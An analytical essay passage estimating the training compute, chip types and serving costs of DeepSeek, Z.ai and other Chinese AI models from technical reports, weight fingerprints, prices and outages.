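Epoch AI's guess for the number of answers per step was 128 times too high, although it had allowed for an error of only a factor of two. Its final estimate of about $1 million for everything between V3 and R1 was still only 3.4 times the published $294,000, because a second error partly offset the first. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as efficiently as pre-training, and it dismissed 5% utilisation as unrealistically low. The published GPU-hours imply utilisation nearer 1%. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, so the average may well have exceeded 4,000 tokens, but even an average of 10,000 would put utilisation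 at about 4%.

Low utilisation makes sense in hindsight, because the model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Chips that finish early may also have to wait for the longest answers. A year later, Denain and Wu used a utilisation of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning in their appendix, but 5% to 20% in their main text.

Epoch AI had also run a cross-check, which failed to expose either error. Epoch multiplied the number of tokens generated by DeepSeek's prices for V3's output and got $600,000 to $2.2 million, which seemed consistent with the first estimate. But both calculations used the same guess about answers per step, so some agreement was inevitable. With the real settings, the cross-check gives about $23,000 at the undiscounted price, far below the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero.

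The estimate gave the right impression that R1's extra training cost little compared with V3's, but the compute calculation behind it was off by a factor of about 100. For V3, DeepSeek had published both $N$ and $D$, so outsiders only had to multiply.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again gives active parameters and tokens, this time for two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion. The rule gives

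$$\text{Pro: } 6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

$$\text{Flash: } 6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (32 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Pro therefore took about three times V3's pre-training compute, and Flash about three quarters of it.

These are probably underestimates. DeepSeek began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, where attention takes far more compute than in V3's pre-training. A new attention design reduces the extra compute by skipping most of the comparisons between tokens, but it is hard for outsiders to work out by how much. The training was also less smooth than V3's. DeepSeek described sudden jumps in the model's error and returns to earlier saved copies, and the steps it repeated don't count towards $D$. One remedy slowed training by about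 20% while switched on, but DeepSeek used it only after a jump and called the overall overhead negligible.

The bigger difference from V3 is that DeepSeek's account of V4's pre-training doesn't give GPU-hours. Outsiders can calculate the number of operations but can't check it against reported GPU-hours, so they can only estimate what the run would have needed on assumed hardware. If DeepSeek had used H800s at the speed it got from them for V3, V4-Pro would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours, or 160 days on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips and 33 days on 10,000 chips. DeepSeek may have used other chips, in which case these figures don't describe the actual run.

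### Compute cannot be read back from capability

A model's performance alone is not a reliable guide to its training compute. Some of the doubt about V3 arose because it seemed too good for $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so people suspected that DeepSeek had used more. But in Epoch AI's comparison, Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, took about twice V3's training compute and scored significantly lower. It lacked many of V3's design improvements, and its training data may also have been worse. Anyone who had estimated V3's compute from Llama's performance would have concluded that V3 needed more than $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

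DeepSeek also outscored one of its own older models on most tests while using less compute. V4-Flash took less pre-training compute than V3, and therefore less than V3.2, a later model that DeepSeek built on V3. When DeepSeek compared V4-Flash and V3.2 before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 tests. It did worse on some coding and mathematics tests, scoring 56.8 against V3.2's 63.9 on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming. The scores are DeepSeek's own, but it ran both models under the same settings and had little reason to make its older model look bad.

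If compute needs fall fourfold each year, the rate SemiAnalysis cited, then misjudging how advanced a developer's methods are by six months changes the inferred compute by a factor of two. A one-year error changes it by a factor of four, which is more than the whole difference between V3 and V4-Pro. Outsiders rarely know a rival's methods to within six months, especially when the rival's best ideas are recent and unpublished.

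### Gains that the rule misses

$6ND$ is a rule for pre-training. If $C_{\text{post}}$ is the compute for post-training, the total for a model is

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 6ND + C_{\text{post}}.$$

The second term was small enough to ignore when DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, but that may no longer be true. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them. The $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ figure excludes both steps.

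Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the clearest case. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai also wrote in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3."

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
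| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complex tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software-engineering tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| ExploitBench | Turning security flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work with several tools | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office and professional work in 44 occupations (rating) | 1,508 | 1,769 |

Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but outside testers also found a large improvement. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, produced the GDPval-AA ratings. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects.

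News reports disagree about the model's size. KrASIA, citing Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, gave 743 billion parameters, while *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) gave 753 billion, which matches the count of the published weights on the model's page. Tang may have left out some auxiliary layers. The discrepancy doesn't matter here, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base and so have the same pre-training term. An outsider who tracked Z.ai by $6ND$ would have recorded no new training compute between June and August.

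How much compute Z.ai used is unknown. IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026) described tens of times more practice environments for long tasks, a wider variety of them, and a very long period of post-training. We can't convert this into FLOP without knowing how many attempts the model made per environment and how long they were. The scores suggest that what the model practised mattered as well as how long it practised. It improved much more on long programming tasks, which Z.ai's new environments resembled, than on Agents' Last Exam. Z.ai also rewarded the model for finding security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the model's ability to build attacks improved more than the company had intended.

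Even a good estimate of post-training FLOP would understate the hardware it occupies. On the settings DeepSeek published, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 0.2% as many operations as V3's pre-training but 3.8% as many GPU-hours, because the chips were idle so much of the time. If Z.ai's utilisation was similarly low, GLM-5.3's post-training could have occupied many chips for weeks while adding little to the total FLOP.

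## What engineering choices in technical reports show about hardware

DeepSeek named the H800 in V3's technical report but didn't name a training chip in its account of V4's pre-training. Where a developer leaves out its chips, or outsiders doubt the ones it names, the engineering in its report is another clue. A design choice is evidence of particular hardware to the extent that it would be odd on any other. If outsiders are weighing chip A against chip B and learn of a design choice $d$, Bayes' rule gives

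$$\frac{P(A \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(d \mid A)}{P(d \mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is how many times more likely engineers are to make the choice on chip A than on chip B. If they would make it on either chip because it saves money, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

### V3's traffic problem

DeepSeek trained V3 on servers of eight H800s. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and chips in different servers use a slower network called InfiniBand. To comply with the export rules, Nvidia cut NVLink's combined speed in both directions from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that DeepSeek got about 160 in one direction in practice. InfiniBand supplied each chip with 50. The export rules hadn't slowed InfiniBand, and H100 servers commonly use the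 same network cards.

A mixture-of-experts model puts heavy demands on these links. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each of V3's layers over 64 chips in eight servers, so nearly every token has to travel at nearly every layer. Epoch AI estimated the size of one part of this traffic. A token's internal representation is 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, and it goes to 8 experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens that makes

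$$2 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times 58 \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{20} \text{ bytes}.$$

With 2,048 chips each receiving 50 gigabytes per second, sending the data to the experts in the forward pass takes about 11 days. Returning the results and running the backward pass multiply the traffic several times, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 54-day run if DeepSeek had done nothing about it.

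### V3's remedies, one at a time

DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four servers. One copy went to each server over InfiniBand, and the chips there passed it on over NVLink. Eight experts picked at random would be spread over 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so sending one copy per server cuts Epoch AI's figure of 11 days to about 7.5. The limit of four servers brings that below 6, and DeepSeek halved the remaining time by sending the numbers in 8 bits. These choices all reduce the load on InfiniBand, and a developer with H100s on the same network would have faced the same 11 days and had the same reason to make them.

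The limit of four servers per token is slightly more revealing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand on DeepSeek's servers, so a server could pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts in the time the token took to arrive. On H100s the ratio would be about 7, and two servers would have been enough for a token's eight experts. An H100 user might therefore have set a tighter limit, although a looser one gives the model more freedom in choosing experts.

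DeepSeek also overlapped communication with computation. Otherwise, V3's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text in the forward pass with another in the backward pass, so that the chips can process one while the other's data is in transit. This requires memory for a second copy of the parameters. DeepSeek reported that DualPipe helps even when communication is light, so it would be useful on almost any chip.

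DeepSeek assigned 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800, or 15%, to managing traffic between chips. That is a large share for a developer short of computing power to give up, but it does not clearly point to the H800. The H100 module also has 132 cores, and it too would need to forward tokens arriving over InfiniBand. DeepSeek wrote some of this code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips, which shows who made the chips but little else about them.

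DeepSeek's 8-bit training narrows its hardware down to one generation of chips. Nvidia's older A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, while the H800 and H100 have the same 8-bit units. DeepSeek found that these units keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, which produced errors of nearly 2% in a test multiplication. It got round this by moving partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 products. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* attributes the flaw to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200. The workaround would be odd on a chip without the flaw, but it doesn't help distinguish an H800 from an H100.

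The best evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s is that it avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each layer's matrices and combine their partial results at every layer, usually over NVLink. DeepSeek wrote that it avoided this in training because of the limited NVLink bandwidth. With links more than twice as fast, tensor parallelism would have slowed training less, so avoiding it is somewhat more likely on an H800. This isn't decisive, because DeepSeek had also cut V3's memory use enough to train without tensor parallelism.

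Most of these five choices address the same communication problem, and an engineer who had that problem on any chip would probably adopt several at once. Multiplying their fractions together as if they were separate clues would therefore be a mistake. Together, the choices make Hopper chips very likely but favour the H800 over the H100 only modestly. DeepSeek's own statement that it used H800s is stronger evidence than the design.

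### What V4's design suggests

DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit for V4. Its explanation in *DeepSeek-V4* is better software, which divides a layer's experts into waves. The chips compute one wave while the tokens for the next are arriving. DeepSeek also gave a condition for hiding the communication completely. If $h$ is the length of a token's representation and $d$ is the inner width of an expert, each visit to an expert takes $6hd$ operations and $3h$ bytes of traffic. A chip that performs $C$ operations per second, with a link carrying $B$ bytes per second, can therefore hide the traffic if

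$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144 \text{ operations per byte}.$$

Outsiders can use this formula to compare hardware.

| Link | Bytes per second | Arithmetic speed at which it can hide V4-Pro's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand in V3's cluster | 50 billion | 307 trillion operations per second |
| H800 NVLink, as achieved | 160 billion | 983 trillion |
| GB200 NVLink, joining 72 Blackwell chips | 900 billion | 5,530 trillion |

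The GB200's 8-bit peak is about 5,000 trillion operations per second, and its links could keep up even at that speed, so V4's unrestricted routing suits the system extremely well. Unrestricted routing would also be plausible on H800s, because V3's chips averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, not far above the rate at which InfiniBand alone could hide communication behind computation. The dropped limit is therefore only weak evidence that the chip was a Blackwell.

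V4's 4-bit training doesn't prove that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. The H800, a Hopper chip, lacks Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic but could still do everything this training required. DeepSeek used quantisation-aware training, in which it rounded the expert weights to 4 bits during post-training so that the model would adapt to the lost precision, then converted them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. The conversion loses nothing, and DeepSeek's existing 8-bit training software could handle it unchanged. The 4-bit weights save memory and loading time on any chip that serves the model.

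DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers differently in V4's indexer, which selects the earlier tokens that each new token should attend to. There the model multiplies 4-bit numbers directly, which DeepSeek says speeds up the processing of long texts. The speedup requires 4-bit arithmetic units, which the H800 lacks, so DeepSeek seems to have designed V4 with newer chips in mind. Those chips could be made by Huawei rather than Nvidia, since Huawei has announced 4-bit arithmetic for its Ascend 950 generation. They could also belong to other companies, since anyone can download V4 and serve it.

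DeepSeek wrote most of V4's kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, in a language called TileLang. TileLang code is less tied to one manufacturer than code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so the choice could be preparation for a move to Huawei. DeepSeek says it chose TileLang because its engineers could write fast kernels with less effort, which would appeal to a developer using any chip. The details it gives are mostly about Nvidia. It adjusted TileLang so that results could match hand-written CUDA code bit for bit, and one of its attention kernels uses a form of shared memory that Nvidia introduced with Hopper.

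### Running on a Huawei chip and training on one

V4's report describes DeepSeek's tests of the wave method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. The method was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version for general inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses mattered most. The version DeepSeek published is for Nvidia chips. The tests are good evidence that at least an important part of V4 runs well on Ascend, but hardly any evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 there.

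Serving a model is easier than training it. During serving, the weights stay fixed, the chips perform only the forward pass, and a fault spoils a few customers' requests. In training, thousands of chips must also run the backward pass, store intermediate results and constantly exchange corrections for weeks. Small numerical errors can build up, and a single failed chip can halt the run. After engineers move a model's serving software to a new chip, most of the work of moving its training software may remain.

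R1 illustrates the difference between serving a model on a chip and training it there. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, and in 2025 Huawei published a paper on serving it with CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips. R1 running on CloudMatrix384 was not evidence that China could now train such a model on its own chips. That was still plausible, because Huawei had also reported training a 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which is evidence that at least Huawei's own engineers could train large models on them.

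Less information is available outside Huawei. Meituan advertised LongCat 2.0's independence from American chips but described the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", which means large systems of chips designed specifically for AI and doesn't identify a manufacturer.

### Traces of the chip in the weights

Unemployment Labs' November 2026 analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, looked for traces of the training hardware in published weights, so it does not rely on what developers write. Сизов (2026) reports in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* that the group's leader, Will DePue, is a former OpenAI researcher.

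Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to pseudo-random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. On an AI chip, the program divides this job among the processor cores, so the same seed can produce a different arrangement of numbers on chips with different core counts. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, looking for one whose numbers correlated with the finished weights. A match on 148 cores indicates Nvidia's B200 or B300, and a match on 152 cores indicates the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips.

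| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | First model matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

With so many combinations, some will match by accident. The best of $n$ accidental matches should be about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. The strongest evidence for each Blackwell model ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, but the group also reproduced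 the matches for V4-Flash and K3 on physical Blackwell chips. The only alternative the group found was specially configured AMD hardware, which also needs a licence for export to China. It ruled this out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the others.

This is far stronger evidence than anything in V4's design, but it concerns only where DeepSeek created the initial weights. That step is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. There is no obvious reason to do so with a model this large, so the natural inference, though unproven, is that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell.

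The estimate of how many chips DeepSeek used depends on that inference. Unemployment Labs estimated that V4-Pro's run used 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. Its arithmetic also gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. That match is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the group assumed 35% utilisation, which is almost exactly what V3 achieved measured against the H800's 16-bit peak.

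Readings of Hopper need more caution than readings of Blackwell. They can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 module or an H200, so they don't settle the old question about V3. They also can't show that a developer has no Blackwells. Unemployment Labs listed Z.ai and Alibaba among developers that hadn't switched, because their newest readable models matched Hopper. But later training doesn't erase the original trace, so GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2, would carry the same trace whatever chips Z.ai used for the post-training behind its gains. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code combines Hopper-era weights with a small added part that matches the B200 or B300.

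### The allegations and the replies

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said the claim "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence for it, and DeepSeek did not respond, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). American officials also alleged that DeepSeek was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs noted that neither the officials nor the press published technical evidence.

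The traces in V4's weights support part of the allegation. DeepSeek must have created the initial weights before training on 33 trillion tokens, so it had access to Blackwell chips well before V4's release in April 2026, and perhaps around the time of The Information's report. The weights can't show whether those chips were in China or how DeepSeek got to use them. Nvidia's denial was about smuggling, so it could be correct even if DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Blackwells. Large-scale smuggling is plausible, though. Сизов reported an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to disguise their destination.

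Chinese customers can also lawfully use Nvidia chips located abroad. A customer in Shenzhen, for example, can log in to chips in Malaysia. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu told journalists. The legality of purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is less clear. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells this way. The government issued guidance to close the gap.

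Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaching the export rules by buying GB300 servers and using others in Thailand. He relied on American intelligence that outsiders can't examine, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Four months later, Unemployment Labs found that K3's weights matched the GB200 or GB300, which corroborates the type of chip. The claims about purchases and Thailand, and any conclusion about whether Moonshot broke the law, still depend on the intelligence.

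### How a true report can leave out most of the hardware

DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 H800s for V3 describes one job, and some of the work it leaves out is visible in the same report. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of V2, with some 21 billion active parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens, and compared it with a 16-bit version. By the $6ND$ rule the pair took

$$2 \times 6 \times (21 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

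This test would take about 200,000 GPU-hours at the speed V3 later reached, more than DeepSeek's published total for R1. DeepSeek didn't state which chips ran it, but a technical report is meant to explain a model and wouldn't be expected to list the company's chips.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* comes closer to describing the company's limits. It reports that DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". This is useful evidence that export controls kept DeepSeek from building the cluster it wanted, though the 2,000 figure excludes any chips on other networks.

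V4's report is less informative because its account of infrastructure and pre-training omits the chip, the cluster size and the GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had used its lawful H800s again, it could have named them with little trouble, so the change makes it somewhat more likely that it used chips that would be more awkward to disclose. But DeepSeek at first also left out the compute used for R1, and the figures it later published gave no sign of hidden chips.

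## Prices, rate limits and outages as evidence of computing capacity

A developer can leave its chips out of a technical report, as DeepSeek did for V4, but it has to publish prices to sell access to a model, and customers notice when the service is short of capacity. Prices and shortages are evidence mainly about the chips that serve customers, and much less about those used for research and training.

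### The parts of a price

Suppose a chip costs $r$ dollars an hour and can process $q$ million tokens an hour when full, and customers use a share $u$ of that capacity. The price per million tokens is then

$$P = \frac{r}{q\,u}\,(1+m),$$

where $m$ is the markup, which is negative if the developer sells at a loss. Outsiders see only $P$. If chips cost $2 an hour and are half full, a price of $1 fits a model efficient enough for each chip to handle 10 million tokens an hour, sold at a 150% markup. It also fits 4 million tokens an hour with no markup, or 1 million with the developer losing $3 on every million tokens. For the same traffic, the loss-making developer needs ten times as many chips as the efficient one, so a low price alone doesn't indicate whether a rival has many chips or few.

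In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI thought most of this 27-fold difference came from margins, with DeepSeek selling close to cost and OpenAI taking a large markup, though it couldn't rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run. Five weeks later, DeepSeek published figures that make it doubtful that it was selling close to cost.

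### DeepSeek's account of one day

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek described how it had served V3 and R1 over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February. It used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800s, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At DeepSeek's usual assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost

$$226.75 \times 8 \times 24 \times \$2 = \$87{,}072.$$

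The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion tokens of input and generated 168 billion tokens of output. For 56.3% of the input, DeepSeek could reuse stored results from text it had already processed. This *cached* input takes little computing, and developers charge less for it. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists R1's prices at the time, which outsiders can use to reconstruct the revenue DeepSeek calculated.

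| Tokens | Billions | R1 price per million | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Uncached input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of $562,000 exceeded its $87,072 rental cost by 545%, the profit figure that made headlines. DeepSeek did not earn that much because its web and app chatbots were free, V3 cost customers less than R1, and night-time use was discounted. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* quoted the company's warning that actual revenue was substantially lower. Still, DeepSeek needed to collect only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent.

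The unit cost is more useful than the profit figure because it doesn't depend on who paid. Dividing the whole $87,072 by the number of output tokens gives $0.52 per million, which includes the cost of processing the input. R1's price was four times that, so DeepSeek was charging paying customers well above its hardware cost. The figure also makes it harder to explain o1's price by margin alone. If o1 had cost as much per token to run as R1, OpenAI would have been charging more than 100 times its hardware cost. It seems more likely that o1 also cost much more to run, but outsiders can't measure how much more because its weights are closed.

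### From tokens to chips

An outsider who knows how many tokens a developer serves can estimate the number of chips by dividing by the speed of each server. For V3 and R1 there is an independent measurement of that speed. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, ran V3 on 96 rented H100s and described the results in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each eight-chip server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. A day has 86,400 seconds, so DeepSeek's traffic would take

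$$\frac{266 \times 10^{9}}{86{,}400 \times 52{,}300} + \frac{168 \times 10^{9}}{86{,}400 \times 22{,}300} \approx 59 + 87 = 146 \text{ servers},$$

or about 1,170 chips. With the slower speeds that LMSYS measured on 4,000-token inputs, the answer is about 1,380. DeepSeek's actual average was 1,814. The estimate is too low partly because a real service can't keep every machine full all day, but for a calculation from public numbers it is decent. Its main weakness is that it needs the number of tokens served, which DeepSeek disclosed for a single day of its own choosing.

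Even an exact count would cover only the chips assigned to serving. At night, when fewer people used the chatbot, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training. The peak of 2,224 chips is therefore the minimum it could have had, and a low estimate of its total if SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000.

### What independent hosts add

Open weights let companies other than the developer sell access to a model. A host that rents chips at market rates and had no part in training the model has little reason to sell below its running costs for long, so the lowest price such hosts maintain is a ceiling on what the model costs to run. Comparing a Chinese developer's low price with that ceiling is the best available check on whether the price depends on a subsidy.

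LMSYS put the cost of V3 at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That estimate is a little low because it covers only the machines that generate the output, running at full load. At 22,300 tokens a second, a server generates about 80 million tokens an hour, which at $0.20 per million comes to $16, the hourly rent for eight chips at $2 each. Processing the input would add about $0.085 per million input tokens at the same rent. Both figures are still far below DeepSeek's prices, and R1 has the same architecture as V3, so DeepSeek could have sold either model at a profit without outside help.

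Advertised prices need more care than measured costs, because a host may run a promotion. *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (overfeed.news, 2026) includes a log of prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach models on many hosts. The output price of one version of V4-Flash fell from $1.32 to $0.133 on 24 October 2026, returned to $1.32 two days later, and dropped to $0.238 two days after that. Running costs don't change tenfold in two days, so such a short-lived price is a poor upper limit on the cost of running the model. For the newer V4.1-Flash, the log repeatedly lists $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, which were DeepSeek's own off-peak rates according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). The lower entries in between probably came from other hosts.

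The ceiling also depends on how busy the host is. A chip has to load a model's weights from memory to process a batch of requests, so each request costs less when more of them share the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, different requests use different experts, so a large batch may need nearly all of the model's parameters, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. The host therefore needs unusually large batches, and so many more users, to bring down the cost per token.

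The hardware cost per token depends heavily on how many requests a system handles at once. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running V4-Pro on a 72-chip GB200 system at $0.057 per million tokens with about 9,900 simultaneous requests and $0.989 with about 41. Those tests used eight input tokens for every output token. With the same mix and nothing cached, DeepSeek's prices averaged about $1.93 per million tokens before a discount in spring 2026 and $0.48 after it. The discounted price would have been very profitable on full machines but would have caused a heavy loss on nearly empty ones.

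Software matters about as much. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers made V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips in the first 26 days after its release, without changing the model. A service that is slow or expensive in the weeks after a launch may just be running new code that engineers haven't optimized yet.

### What CAISI and AISI measured

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, and one model may use far more tokens than another on the same task. Two government bodies have measured the cost per task.

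CAISI compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither significantly weaker nor significantly more expensive per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4-Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4-Pro's uncached input cost more than twice as much, but its output and cached input cost less, so the result depended on how much the models read and wrote on each task. This is a modest advantage over a small American model, much smaller than the 27-fold gap between R1 and o1.

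In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much bigger differences. The institute had models attack simulated corporate networks, known as cyber ranges, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The two bodies judged V4-Pro so differently partly because they compared it with different models, and partly because DeepSeek cut its prices between their assessments. CAISI used the undiscounted rates. DeepSeek then made a temporary 75% discount permanent in May, and reversed much of it in August. The table combines rates from Geo News (2026), Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026).

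| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted, late April 2026 | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| Discounted, made permanent in May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| From mid-August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| From mid-August, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |

At the discounted rates, V4-Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's tasks, and cheaper on all seven.

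AISI's $1.19 figure is even more sensitive to the price list. The run used a hundred million tokens, so it cost barely more than a cent per million, when uncached input cost 44 cents per million. At least 98% of the tokens must therefore have been billed as cached input, since the model was rereading its own earlier work at every step. DeepSeek had chosen to charge almost nothing for cached input, and in August it raised the peak-hour price of those tokens twelvefold. The same run would then have cost roughly $7 to $8 at peak hours, even though the computing was the same.

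GLM-5.2 is another reason not to read these numbers as computing costs. Its run cost 39 times as much as V4-Pro's, although the model has less than half as many parameters. AISI noted that it had not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so the real computing costs may differ from its estimates. CAISI likewise ran V4-Pro on rented H200s and B200s and then applied DeepSeek's list prices. Both results are good evidence of what a customer would have paid on a particular date, but neither body published what the computing itself cost.

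### Shortages

A service runs short of capacity when demand exceeds what the chips assigned to serving can handle. The developer decides how many chips to assign, so a shortage puts an upper bound on that number but not on the developer's total stock. A surge in demand can also cause a shortage at a company with plenty of chips. A shortage is better evidence of scarce chips when it outlasts the surge, or when the developer predicted it and named a cause.

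DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and soon had more users than it could serve. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that on 6 February the company stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because of "server resource constraints". Existing balances still worked, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*. Top-ups resumed after nearly three weeks, with a warning that capacity would stay tight during the day (The Japan Times, 2025).

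Sudden demand can explain why DeepSeek began turning away money, but it explains less well why a company with access to tens of thousands of chips did so for three weeks. Days after reopening, DeepSeek was serving its models on at most 2,224 chips, all of them H800s. SemiAnalysis's total implies that the group also had about 30,000 H20s, and it is odd that DeepSeek seems to have served its models on none of them. The H20s may have arrived late, been in use for High-Flyer's trading, or been fewer than SemiAnalysis's total implies. DeepSeek may also have preferred to keep chips for research. The episode is some evidence against a large idle stock, but we can't tell from it whether the stock was small or was large and already in use.

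The price rise that month is even weaker evidence of computing capacity, because it came from the end of an introductory offer. DeepSeek nearly doubled V3's input price to $0.27 and raised its output price to $1.10. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* linked the increase to the rush of users, but Epoch AI had already given $1.10 as V3's undiscounted output price in January.

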